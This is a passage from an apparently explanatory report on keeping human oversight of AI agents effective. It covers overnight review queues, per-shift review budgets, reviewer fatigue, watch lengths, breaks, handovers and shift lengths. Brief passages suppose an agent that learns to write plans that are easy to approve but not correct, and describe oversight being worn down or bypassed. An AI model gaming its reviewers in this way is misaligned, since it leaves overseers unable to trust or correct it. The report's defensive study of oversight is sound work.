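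The rule also moves work into the morning. Suppose a company's agents have held 40 actions between 5 p.m. and 9 a.m., and two reviewers start at 9. Each decision takes six minutes, so together they can answer 20 requests an hour. They would finish at 11 a.m. if nothing else arrived, but the agents send eight new requests an hour during the day. The queue therefore shrinks by only 12 an hour and isn't empty until 12:20 p.m., even if neither reviewer takes a break.

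If each decision takes 12 minutes, the reviewers can answer only ten an hour, so the queue shrinks by two an hour. They would need 20 working hours to empty it, but another 40 actions arrive the next morning, so the backlog grows every day.

The backlog is larger after a weekend. At the same overnight rate of 2.5 actions an hour, 160 held actions accumulate in the 64 hours from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday. With six-minute decisions and eight-hour days, the reviewers reduce the queue by 96 on Monday, start Tuesday with 104 after more arrive overnight, and don't catch up until about 1 p.m. on Wednesday. A company in this position needs some weekend reviewers or fewer actions that require review.

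Reviewers should also take urgent actions first. If six of Monday's actions are due by 10 a.m., reviewers who start with them can finish them by 9:18, but if they work in order of arrival, the last of the six could wait until 5 p.m. The hardest decisions should come next, because concentration also tends to fall after lunch, according to HSE. Reviewers with a long queue may still be tempted to approve actions without reading them, which is a reason to limit each reviewer's load.

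Hospitals have a similar problem with cases that arrive overnight. Patient Safety Solutions reports that surgeons often prefer to operate at night because waiting would disrupt their schedule the next day. It suggests reserving some daytime operating slots for these cases and giving the on-call surgeon no planned operations the following morning. A company that holds agent actions overnight should likewise keep its reviewers' mornings free, or staff will have a reason to push actions through at night.

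### When waiting is more dangerous

Waiting is only worthwhile if it costs less than the mistakes it prevents. Let *W* be the number of hours until the staffed day, *c* the expected harm from each hour of delay, and *L* the loss if someone gets the operation wrong. If the chance of getting it wrong is *p*<sub>night</sub> at night and *p*<sub>day</sub> by day, it is better to wait when

*cW* < (*p*<sub>night</sub> − *p*<sub>day</sub>)*L*.

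Suppose a company discovers a security flaw at 1 a.m., eight hours before its engineers start work. It estimates a 0.5% chance per hour of an attack that would cost $1 million, so waiting has an expected cost of about $40,000. A botched repair would cost $200,000, and the chance of one is 5% by day and 10% at night. Repairing the flaw at night therefore adds an expected $10,000, so the company should do it immediately, even if the chance of a botched night repair were 15%. If the flaw were so hard to reach that the chance of an attack were 0.01% per hour, waiting would have an expected cost of only $800, and the company should leave the repair until morning.

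The probabilities in such a calculation are mostly guesses, but the surgical results suggest that the extra risk at night is often modest. Postponing an operation therefore makes most sense when the delay has almost no downside.

AWS makes an exception for urgent changes such as security fixes, shortening the waits between stages but skipping none. Very experienced engineers review the code and its urgency, the team keeps other changes from interfering, and people actively watch the release. These precautions need several alert people, whom a company may not have at 1 a.m. It may instead be able to turn off the affected function until morning, which requires less judgement than a repair and is easy to reverse.

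An employer should write its list of exceptions during the day. Whether something is urgent enough to break the rule is a difficult judgement, and a tired person making it at 2 a.m. may choose whichever answer lets them stop thinking about it.

Some emergency patients can't wait at all, and others can wait only for a limited time. Boutera and colleagues note that survival after a hip fracture is better when surgery is done within 24 to 48 hours. Norwegian hospitals cut the share of these operations done at night from 22% in 2005 to 7.1% in 2023. A patient who arrives at 10 p.m. can usually wait until morning if an operating theatre is free then. If the morning is already full, the patient may wait through a second night, and the delay could become more dangerous than having a tired surgeon operate.

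## Limiting how many decisions reach each reviewer

A company that holds its agents' risky actions for human review also has to decide how many each reviewer should see. Each request is another chance to catch a mistake, but it also uses some of the reviewer's attention. Someone who has approved 60 harmless actions may approve the 61st without reading it, even if it would delete the customer database.

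### When more review makes a system less safe

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this problem. Software called a guard checks each action that an agent proposes and either allows it or escalates it, which means passing it to a person. If ℓ is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

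The reviewer's reliability is 100% up to the capacity *C*, then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 50% at the 50th review and 20% from the 65th onward.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a shift and every tenth one is dangerous. If the guard escalates all 100 to this reviewer, the reviewer catches 5.2 of the ten dangerous actions on average. If the guard escalates only 25, including eight of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches all eight. Escalating everything would be slightly safer if a worse guard included only five of the dangerous actions in its 25.

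Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Fixed rules scored the clear cases and a language model scored the rest.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
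| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so the results show only what would happen if reviewers tired in this way. The model also overstates how accurate fresh reviewers are, since they miss things too.

Deciding what counts as dangerous was also difficult. Turan was the only person who labelled the actions, and when a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the three agreed only moderately. The "pragmatic" reviewer marked 87 actions as safe and the "cautious" one marked 45. An employer who tells a guard to escalate only dangerous actions still has to choose how much risk to accept.

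The order of requests matters a lot in this model. Even a tired reviewer who catches only one in five dangerous actions is better than no reviewer. Extra requests do harm by tiring the reviewer before a dangerous one arrives. A reviewer with a morning backlog can avoid this by reviewing the riskiest actions first, but one who answers requests as they arrive overnight can't.

### Software that allows for a tired reviewer

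Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. Ideally, it hands a case over when the person is at least as likely as the system to be right. Most methods treat the person's reliability as fixed, but two papers from 2026 let it change during a session.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a system to get as many answers right as possible while keeping a person's share of the work within set limits. The system counts how many cases the person has already handled. The study used simulated people, whose accuracy rose during a short warm-up and then declined along an S-shaped curve.

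The system beat four earlier methods on four collections of images. On one collection, Zhang and colleagues averaged accuracy over all the ways of dividing the work between person and AI. Their system scored 76.2 out of 100 under normal fatigue, compared with 71.6 for the next best method. When the simulated person did not tire, the gap was smaller (79.7 against 77.3), and dividing the work had no advantage over giving it all to the person or all to the AI.

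Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with one published curve from real people reading mammograms, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. That is a meaningful loss, but Turan's reviewer with a capacity of 25 falls much further, from 100% to 20%, over the same number. The mammogram study that Hemmerich and colleagues cite found no decline in sensitivity.

The system in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) is designed to minimise total errors over a session without assuming a particular fatigue curve. It learns when a person tends to do badly and tracks whether their recent answers were correct. In an image-labelling test based on accuracy patterns from three real online workers, the system was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than a method that ignored time. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the workers'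 actual answers, though the smallest could be due to chance.

They had chosen those three workers because the workers' accuracy changed so much. Of 2,571 people who each labelled 200 images, only 18 became more than ten points less accurate in the second half. In a separate test on chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues took the timing of fatigue from a study of radiology trainees but exaggerated its effect, because realistic changes were too small to affect which cases the system should pass on. Labelling pictures of cats and trucks is easy and the session was short, so most people's accuracy may well fall more over a night of difficult approvals. Still, these data give no reason to expect accuracy to collapse after a few dozen decisions.

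Both systems let the AI decide more when the person is tired. That is reasonable for sorting images, where researchers can measure the AI's accuracy. But companies assign people to oversee agents because agents can be wrong without detecting it. If the reviewer is too tired to judge an agent's request to delete a database, the agent should wait or ask someone else. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can reduce human oversight and say that experts should be able to override it. Their approach also requires a record of which of the person's past answers were right, and a company may never find out whether a particular approval was a mistake.

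### Workload, repetition and hours on duty

People use "alert fatigue" and "approval fatigue" for several problems that need different remedies. A reviewer may have too many cases, see the same kind of case too often, or have been at work too long.

Radiology has some of the best measurements of workload. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, examined 643 errors among more than 250,000 brain and spine scans at a US hospital. The error rate rose from 1.34 per 1,000 scans on shifts where a radiologist read 19 or fewer to 3.03 on shifts with 67 to 90, which is 2.26 times as high.

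One recommended limit is 19 to 26 scans per shift. National guidelines allow up to six scans an hour in the UK and four in Japan, which would be 54 and 36 over a nine-hour shift.

The extra errors may come from rushing as much as from fatigue, since someone who reads 80 scans in nine hours has less than seven minutes for each. Ivanovic and colleagues also didn't adjust for shift length or scan difficulty. An earlier error analysis by the same lead author (summarised in Medical Xpress, 2023) linked higher volume to errors on weekdays but not at weekends.

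Security teams receive so many alerts that even well-rested analysts can't respond to them all. Teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, can't deal with 67% of them (about 3,000), and consider 83% to be false positives, according to figures from the security company Vectra AI cited in *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026).

It is less clear how much analysts' decisions worsen over a shift. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) includes this decline in its definition of alert fatigue, but cites only analysts' own impressions and practitioners' reports as evidence.

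Repeated alerts can make people less likely to respond, even when a heavier workload doesn't. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to computer reminders about recommended care. Clinicians with more patients or visits were no less likely to accept a reminder. But each additional reminder per visit reduced the likelihood of acceptance by 30%, and each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats reduced it by 10%. An employer whose reviewers are ignoring repeated alerts should remove the duplicates before hiring more people.

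People who get tired of medical alerts or an agent's requests choose the answer that lets them get on with their work, which means dismissing the alert or approving the request. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar permission prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure.

Some users turn off approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, when the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Too many requests can therefore lead users to remove human review entirely.

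In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined whether 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents came to approve it out of habit. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in their latest tenth of reviews than in their earliest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

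The agents' code may have improved, which would justify approving more of it with fewer comments. Yu and colleagues can't rule this out because they didn't measure code quality directly. Ancker and colleagues looked for a similar decline in responses to six new reminders and didn't find one. If reviewers do develop a habit of approving over months, a night's sleep won't undo it. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals.

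**Long hours on duty** can exhaust a reviewer who has handled very few cases. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites research in which radiologists' errors occurred on average 8.97 hours into a shift and peaked between 10 and 12 hours. A limit on cases does little for a reviewer in their eleventh hour at work, who needs a shorter shift.

### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. People who delegate most of a task get less practice at it and lose track of what is happening, so they may accept a fluent explanation they would once have questioned. If developers train an agent on approvals, careless approvals could also teach it to write plans that are easy to approve rather than correct.

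Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, shifts that divide long or high-stakes work among several people, and rotating people between tasks or between doing the same task with and without AI. Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's output. A reviewer who misses one would get a break, a different task or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such checks are a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to rate performance.

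One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often as part of a long plan already under way. The difference is real but doesn't show that the damage lasts. Their evidence comes largely from other kinds of automation, self-reports and early studies, including one of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot.

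Rotation seems worthwhile even if the loss of skill is smaller than estimated, because it also interrupts habitual approval. However, a newcomer knows less about what the agent normally does. Limiting reviews per shift doesn't solve the skill problem, since a reviewer who makes only 20 decisions a day can still forget how to do the underlying work.

### Giving part of the task to software

Better filtering could remove many of these decisions. *CORTEX* (2025) describes security tools that learn from analysts' past decisions and close harmless alerts automatically. These tools reportedly leave analysts with much less work and miss few attacks. If 83% of 4,484 daily alerts are false, a perfect filter would leave about 760. OpenAI's Auto-review does a similar job for coding agents.

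This solution works only if the filter recognises the dangerous cases. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated permission systems missed some dangerous cases when the requests were deliberately ambiguous. A filter can also go out of date. *REFINE* (2026) notes that security teams' criteria for judging alerts change over time, so a fixed policy gradually stops matching them.

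Someone must also be able to correct the filter. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the only alternative to repeated prompts in commercial agents is often an AI reviewer that users may have little or no control over.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that automated checks can help, but argue that no interface improvement alone fixes the fatigue of a long session. Filtering also makes the average remaining case harder, so a person who could review 60 mixed requests may manage only 30 filtered ones. But real problems make up a larger share of the remaining cases, which should make reviewers less reluctant to report them. Filtering looks like the best way to reduce the load, as long as people regularly check a random sample of the requests the filter cleared. Those checks should also count towards the reviewers' limit.

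### Setting a review budget

A review budget is the number of decisions that one person may make in a shift.

1. Remove requests that don't need a person. Combine duplicates, and let fixed rules approve actions that are easy to undo.
2. Time careful reviews of each type of request, and divide the review time in a shift by the result. Leave out breaks and handovers. This gives the most a person could do, which is usually more than they should do.
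3. Find out where quality falls. Plant known errors early and late in the shift, and set the budget below the point where people start to miss more of them. No study cited here gives a safe number for agent requests, and the 19 to 26 scans for radiologists are not a substitute.
4. Count hard requests as more than one. If approving a database deletion takes three times as long as approving an email, it should use three times as much of the budget.
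5. Allow fewer decisions between 2 and 6 a.m. The size of the reduction will be a guess until the employer has test results from those hours.
6. Keep part of the budget for urgent requests.

Suppose a reviewer works from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. and has six hours for reviews after breaks and handovers. At six minutes each, they could review at most 60 requests. Tests show that reviewers miss more problems after about 40, so the employer sets the limit at 40 and reserves eight of those for urgent requests. The agents send eight requests an hour. By 2 a.m., the reviewer has made 32 decisions and takes only urgent requests after that. If one of the eight requests each hour is urgent, the reviewer answers four more by 6 a.m., and the other 28 that arrive in those four hours wait for the day shift.

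If the day shift can't review these as well as its own requests within its limit, the company needs another reviewer or fewer requests. It should not raise the guard's threshold until the requests fit, because that would let through actions it had thought a person should see.

The employer should decide in advance what happens when the budget runs out:

- If another reviewer has budget left, the request goes to them.
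- If nobody does and the action can safely wait, the agent holds it for the day shift.
- If waiting would cause serious harm, the reviewer goes over budget, and a rested colleague checks the decision as soon as possible.

An unanswered request should never be treated as an approval. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of systems with many agents. To prevent this, software can stop agents from starting new tasks when, say, three-quarters of the reviewers' decision budget is used up, much as Zoox can reduce the number of robotaxis available when its remote staff are busy.

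## How long one person should watch before a break

A review budget is little use to someone on continuous watch, who may have nothing to decide all night. They need a limit on the **watch**, the unbroken time one person spends looking at the display. A **shift** is the whole period on duty, including breaks and other work. People at sea and in traffic centres often call the whole shift a watch, so the ten-hour "night watch" at the Spanish vessel traffic centres is a shift here.

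A shift can be much longer than any single watch within it. According to *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), controllers spent an average of 4.01 hours of each eight-hour shift directing traffic in 2025. The FAA thinks better scheduling could raise this to more than five hours. How much the extra hour would tire controllers depends partly on how managers divide the total into watches, since four hours could mean eight half-hour watches or two two-hour watches.

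### Limits in use

Airport security has one of the strictest limits. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), people who screen baggage by X-ray should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then look at none for at least ten. The rule applies only when images arrive without interruption. Screeners can spend the ten minutes on another job at the checkpoint, because the rule doesn't require rest.

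*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) cites an airport security expert who said the 20-minute limit probably came from general vigilance research, in which performance often falls after about 15 minutes. The limit did not come from research on X-ray images.

| Work | Watch before a break or change of task | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cervical cancer screening | 10 to 15 minutes | Regulation |
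| Airport X-ray images in the EU | 20 minutes | Regulation |
| Radar and similar constant monitoring | 30 minutes | Mackworth's recommendation |
| Air traffic control by day | About 2 hours | Recommendation from a research review |

The first and third rows come from *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024). It also describes an early report on wartime radar operators, whose detection fell after 30 minutes when they searched for submarines and after 45 when they searched for aircraft. The air traffic figure comes from *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* (Terenzi, Ricciardi and Di Nocera, 2022), which suggests a half-hour break for every two hours of work and cites a study in which controllers' performance fell after 2.5 to 3 hours. May Mobility's 75 minutes for remote robotaxi staff is between the radar and air traffic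 figures.

Air traffic controllers probably last longer because they have more to do. They plan routes and resolve conflicts between aircraft, while a radar operator searching for submarines mostly waits. Someone watching an automated system that rarely fails is closer to the radar operator, so two hours would be a poor starting point for the length of their watch.

### Trials of longer watches

Buser and colleagues tested the EU limit at a working airport for four months. They randomly assigned screeners to watch for up to 60 minutes or for the usual 20, and analysed results from 22 people in the first group and 19 in the second. The screening software inserted pictures of weapons and other threats into real baggage images so the researchers could measure detection. The long-watch group found 85.5% of these threats and the short-watch group 85.7%.

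Within the long-watch group, detection fell over time only when images arrived quickly. At those times, the screeners also worked faster. An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez found the same pattern. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, they missed 6% of threats at first, 8% after 20 minutes and 13% after 30. At slower rates, the share missed stayed level.

The airport trial gives less support to a 60-minute watch than its design suggests, because screeners could stop when they felt tired and their sessions averaged about 35 minutes. Fifteen of them answered a survey and said, on average, that screening became difficult after 39 minutes and that about 32 minutes was ideal. Buser and colleagues suggest allowing 30 to 40 minutes if other airports get similar results. They analysed only sessions between 4 a.m. and 8 p.m., so the trial provides little evidence about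 night watches.

### Whether the decrement occurs in real work

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues argue that laboratory studies have misled regulators because volunteers know that nobody will be hurt if they miss something. In their own study, 360 specialists read mammograms from more than a million women in England as part of their normal work. The specialists' cancer detection rate did not fall over as many as 200 women's mammograms read without a break of 20 minutes or more, which is about two hours of reading at the typical pace.

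Readers also raised fewer false alarms as a session went on. They recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start and 3.24% by the 200th case. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that breast-screening experts should choose how long to work without a break.

They found only four earlier studies of the question in real work, with mixed results. The first was the wartime radar report. The second, a later study of 16 radar operators, found no decline. The third was the airport trial. The fourth, of 610,104 Norwegian women, found that correct cancer detections fell by 5% over the first 100 cases while false alarms fell by 19%, but it could not rule out other causes, such as readers putting difficult cases aside.

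Growing reluctance to report a problem could explain both mammogram results. *Temporal effects in a security inspection task* (Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, 2007) found this change in certified screeners who inspected X-rays for four hours. Their correct detections and false alarms both fell, but they could still tell threats from harmless items as well as before. The English mammogram readers started out recalling many healthy women, so they could become more reluctant to recall without missing many more cancers. An overseer who is already reluctant to report problems has less room to become more so without missing real ones.

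The readers also controlled their own pace. They could look longer at a difficult image or stop for coffee, which a person watching live video from a vehicle can't do. The English results are therefore a good argument against a 20-minute limit on every kind of oversight, but they don't show that someone can watch a live display for two hours.

Even among live displays, the right length for a watch varies. According to *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, detection falls faster when events come quickly, when people have to hold a lot in memory, and when the signs of trouble are faint. People also differ a great deal. In the airport trial, differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time on task, workload, date and time of day combined.

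### What a break restores

A short rest can help, at least briefly. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, had 266 students watch for small ovals that flashed slightly farther from the centre of a screen than usual. After nearly two minutes, one group rested for 1.76 minutes, another switched to watching for a rare letter, and a third carried on. All three then did the original task again. The results below use a sensitivity scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

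| During the interruption | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Slowing of responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rest | 0.915 | 0.931 | 18 milliseconds |
| Watching for letters | 0.910 | 0.886 | 33 milliseconds |
| Same task | 0.908 | 0.883 | 70 milliseconds |

Switching to another watching task reduced the loss of speed somewhat, but accuracy fell about as much as it did without any interruption. The experiment tested people for less than a minute afterwards, so it doesn't show how long the benefit of resting lasted.

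A different kind of task may work better. Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki (2025), in *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering*, gave 45 students a monotonous task in which they pressed a key for every digit except 3. Halfway through, some watched a three-minute landscape film, some took a test in naming the colours of words, and the rest carried on. Accuracy fell significantly only in the group that carried on, though mind-wandering increased over time in all three groups.

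The colour test requires a decision every few seconds, while watching for a rare letter is more of the same monitoring. That may explain why only the switch to the colour test helped, though the groups in Chen and colleagues' study were small. The psychologist Alejandro Lleras, quoted by the University of Illinois, argues that briefly dropping a goal and then returning to it keeps people focused. If so, changing tasks could help even without a full rest. An overseer who moves from one live display to another probably isn't getting a break. Half an hour of writing up incidents might count as one, but rest is the safer choice.

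The benefit of a break is temporary. In *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement*, a 15-minute rest made people respond faster immediately afterwards, but the gain was gone by the end of the session. Terenzi and colleagues cite two studies in which attention improved for only the first half hour after a break. One long break at 3 a.m. therefore can't replace regular short ones.

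People also need to know when the break will end. Helton and Russell showed the resting group a countdown, because waiting for a task to restart at an unknown moment can become a vigilance task. An overseer who listens for an alarm during a break is in a similar position, so the person on a break shouldn't also be the emergency backup.

Breaks may be worth having even when they don't improve detection. In a 60-minute X-ray simulation (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020, *Why stop after 20 minutes?*), screeners performed equally well with and without ten-minute breaks, but those who took breaks felt less distress.

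A break for a nap must be much longer. In a New Zealand study that Terenzi and colleagues describe, 28 controllers had 40 minutes to nap on night shifts and slept for about 20. Their performance improved, but not for the whole shift. Other researchers recommend another 20 to 30 minutes to wake up fully, so the break lasts more than an hour. The FAA's *Relief Periods* (2026) describes a plan to let US controllers nap during breaks if staffing and workload permit, though supervisors must not let anyone sleep in the area where controllers direct aircraft.

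### Feedback and planted faults

Psychologists use the term "knowledge of results" for telling people whether their answers were right. Airport screeners get this immediately when the software inserts a threat. It may have helped screeners in the airport trial stay attentive, but both groups received it, so the trial can't show how much.

Planted faults also make problems less rare. Carnegie Mellon University describes a two-hour simulation of security-camera monitoring in which people missed about 45% of threats when the session included two and 25% when it included 25. That supports adding test faults to a quiet display, although the simulation didn't isolate the effect of feedback. An employer who plants faults should still tell overseers promptly which ones they missed, since this takes almost no effort.

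### The cost of changing over

Shorter watches mean more handovers, in which one overseer passes information and responsibility to the next. The Flight Safety Foundation describes research in which air traffic controllers made the most errors in their first 30 minutes on position. The researchers assumed that poor handover briefings were partly to blame.

Such counts can exaggerate the danger of the first few minutes, because every watch includes them but many end before the second hour. Bailey (2012), in *Analysis of En Route Operational Errors*, therefore proposed a measure of risk that accounts for how long controllers spend on position. Even so, someone who has just sat down may not know that a sensor has been unreliable since midnight. The outgoing overseer should mention such problems before leaving, and both should look at the display together for a minute or two.

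### Choosing a watch length

1. Start from the most similar job. For a live display with faint signs of trouble, try 20 minutes. For logs that the overseer can pause, try 30 to 40.
2. Choose a length that works in the busiest hour. An average can hide the periods when people speed up and miss more.
3. Let people end a watch early without penalty, and make sure someone can take over.
4. Test the length with planted faults, as for a review budget. If overseers miss more near the end of a watch, shorten the watch by five minutes. If they don't after several weeks, try adding five. Track false alarms too, in case people are becoming more reluctant to report problems.
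5. Shorten the watch at night, when Terenzi and colleagues recommend longer and more frequent breaks. Cutting it by a third between 2 and 6 a.m., for example from 30 minutes to 20, is a reasonable first guess to test during those hours.
6. Stop shortening when handovers take up too much of the watch. A two-minute handover is 10% of a 20-minute watch but 20% of a ten-minute one. If people still miss too much after ten minutes, the employer should automate the detection or stop running the system at night.

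### An hour with three people and two screens

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe cover two live displays, each watching for at most 20 minutes before a ten-minute break. Their rotation repeats every hour.

| Minutes past the hour | Screen 1 | Screen 2 | On a break |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–10 | Ben | Chloe | Ana |
| 10–20 | Ana | Chloe | Ben |
| 20–30 | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
| 30–40 | Chloe | Ben | Ana |
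| 40–50 | Chloe | Ana | Ben |
| 50–60 | Ben | Ana | Chloe |

Each person watches for 40 minutes of every hour, in 20-minute stretches. Ben watches screen 1 from ten minutes before the hour to ten minutes after. Only one screen changes hands at a time. If the next person arrives two minutes early for the handover, their ten-minute break lasts only eight minutes.

If the display suits 40-minute watches, each person could instead watch for 40 minutes and rest for 20. That would cut handovers from six an hour to three.

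Swapping more often wouldn't give the three more rest, because with two screens to cover, each person has to watch for two-thirds of the time. With 15-minute watches, the breaks would shrink to seven and a half minutes. A fourth person would allow 20 minutes off after every 20 on, at the cost of another salary. If one of the three goes home sick, the other two can't take breaks unless the company finds a replacement or pauses the system on one of the screens.

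## Eight-hour or twelve-hour shifts

Short watches still have to fit inside a shift. Employers who staff a post around the clock usually choose between three eight-hour shifts a day and two twelve-hour shifts. Twelve-hour shifts mean fewer handovers, fewer commutes and more days off. Eight-hour shifts give people more time to rest between shifts, and people working at night have been at work for less time when they reach the hardest hours.

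### One post for one week

Suppose four people share one round-the-clock post, with nobody on leave or sick. On eight-hour shifts, each works two mornings, two afternoons and two nights, then has two days off. On 12-hour shifts, each works two days and two nights, then has four days off. Both cycles take eight days and average 42 hours a week per person.

| | 8 h: 7 a.m.–3 p.m. | 8 h: 3–11 p.m. | 8 h: 11 p.m.–7 a.m. | 12 h: 7 a.m.–7 p.m. | 12 h: 7 p.m.–7 a.m. |
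| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mon | Ana | Dan | Chloe | Ana | Dan |
| Tue | Ana | Dan | Chloe | Ana | Dan |
| Wed | Ben | Ana | Dan | Ben | Ana |
| Thu | Ben | Ana | Dan | Ben | Ana |
| Fri | Chloe | Ben | Ana | Chloe | Ben |
| Sat | Chloe | Ben | Ana | Chloe | Ben |
| Sun | Dan | Chloe | Ben | Dan | Chloe |

| | Eight-hour shifts | 12-hour shifts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handovers in the week | 21 | 14 |
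| Hours of cover in the circadian low (2–6 a.m.) | 28 | 28 |
| Time on duty by 6 a.m. | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| Longest time awake, with no nap before the first night | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Time since sleep at the end of the first night, if a nap ends two hours before the shift | 10 hours | 14 hours |
| Shortest rest between shifts | 16 hours | 12 hours |
| Time off after the last night | 48 hours | 96 hours |

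Someone has to cover the circadian low every night. Each of the four people works two nights in eight days under either pattern, so neither reduces exposure to it.

An eight-hour night shift reduces time awake, compared with a 12-hour one, only if people use the later start to sleep in the evening. Both shifts end at 7 a.m., so someone who got up at 7 a.m. the day before and didn't nap has been awake for 24 hours at the end of either. An eight-hour day shift reduces time awake without extra sleep because it ends four hours earlier. Someone who gets up at 5:30 a.m. has been awake for 9.5 hours at the end of an eight-hour day shift and 13.5 hours at the end of a 12-hour one.

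*A field study of sleep and fatigue* followed 20 Australian smelter workers on the same 12-hour pattern for two weeks. They had been awake longest, and felt most tired, at the end of the first night.

The 12-hour roster's best feature is its four days off. Terenzi and colleagues cite research in which people needed three days to recover from a run of night shifts, but the eight-hour roster provides only two days off.

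### What a handover can lose

Suppose a sensor starts giving false readings at 8 a.m. on Monday and nobody repairs it for 24 hours. News of the fault has to pass through three handovers on eight-hour shifts and two on 12-hour shifts. If each handover loses one item in 20, the person on duty at 8 a.m. on Tuesday won't know about the sensor 14% of the time on eight-hour shifts and 10% of the time on 12-hour shifts.

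The loss rate is invented, but the example shows that improving handovers can help more than reducing their number. If people on eight-hour shifts halved their loss rate, the news would be lost only 7% of the time. Going through a written list of open problems together improves a handover and takes a few minutes. Paid overlap between shifts also helps, and Waymo's nine-hour shifts appear to allow an hour of it at each change. Where several people share the screens, they can start at different times so that the whole crew never changes at once.

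Both rosters change over at 7 a.m., when the outgoing person may be too tired to explain much. A change at 4 a.m. would be worse, because both people would be in their circadian low.

### Injuries and shift length

In *Modeling the Impact of the Components of Long Work Hours on Injuries*, Folkard and Lombardi (2006) combined four sets of data on how accident risk changes with hours on duty. They estimate that the average risk over a whole shift is 13% higher for a ten-hour shift than for an eight-hour one, and 27.5% higher for a twelve-hour shift. They derived these figures from the hourly trend rather than by comparing people on different rosters, but a separate study of more than 12,000 men gave very similar results.

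According to the systematic review *Shift and night work and long working hours*, accident risk at around the 12th hour is twice the risk at eight hours. The 27.5% figure is lower because it includes the safer early part of the shift. The hourly figure is more relevant to an employer worried about a fault at 6 a.m., when a night overseer on 12-hour shifts is in their 12th hour.

Folkard and Lombardi also built a model that adds together the effects of shift length, time of day, consecutive shifts and breaks. The table gives its estimates for four ways to work 48 hours, compared with a standard week of five eight-hour days.

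| 48-hour week | Increase in risk |
| --- | --- |
| Six eight-hour days | 3% |
| Four 12-hour days | 25% |
| Six eight-hour nights | 41% |
| Four 12-hour nights | 55% |

Longer shifts add 22 percentage points by day but only 14 by night, partly because staff on longer shifts work fewer nights in a row. Working at night has a larger effect in this model than shift length.

Breaks may matter as much as shift length or time of day. At one engineering plant, injury risk doubled over the two hours between breaks, on both day and night shifts. In a risk model that includes this result, five 12-hour nights with a break every two hours are safer than five 12-hour days with a break every six. *Shift work, safety and productivity* (2003) likewise suggests that a long night shift with frequent breaks could be safer than a shorter one with fewer. The break estimate is the weakest part of the model because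 it comes from a single plant.

Matre, Skogstad and colleagues (2021), in *Safety incidents associated with extended working hours*, reviewed 22 studies and are more cautious. In the three better studies that compared shifts of about 12 hours or more with shifts of eight or less, the risk of an incident was 24% higher on the longer shifts, with a plausible range of 11% to 40%. One of the three is the Finnish hospital study that compared injured employees with themselves at other times. When Matre and colleagues added five weaker studies, the estimate stayed at 24%, but the range widened to include a lower risk. They found no increase in risk when they grouped all shifts over eight hours together, and they rate the certainty of all the evidence as low.

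Reporting habits can also distort injury counts. Folkard and Lombardi describe an engineering company where far fewer people reported injuries at night. A female nurse treated the mostly male workers at a clinic during the day. The clinic closed at night and male security guards gave first aid instead, which probably discouraged people from seeking treatment for minor injuries.

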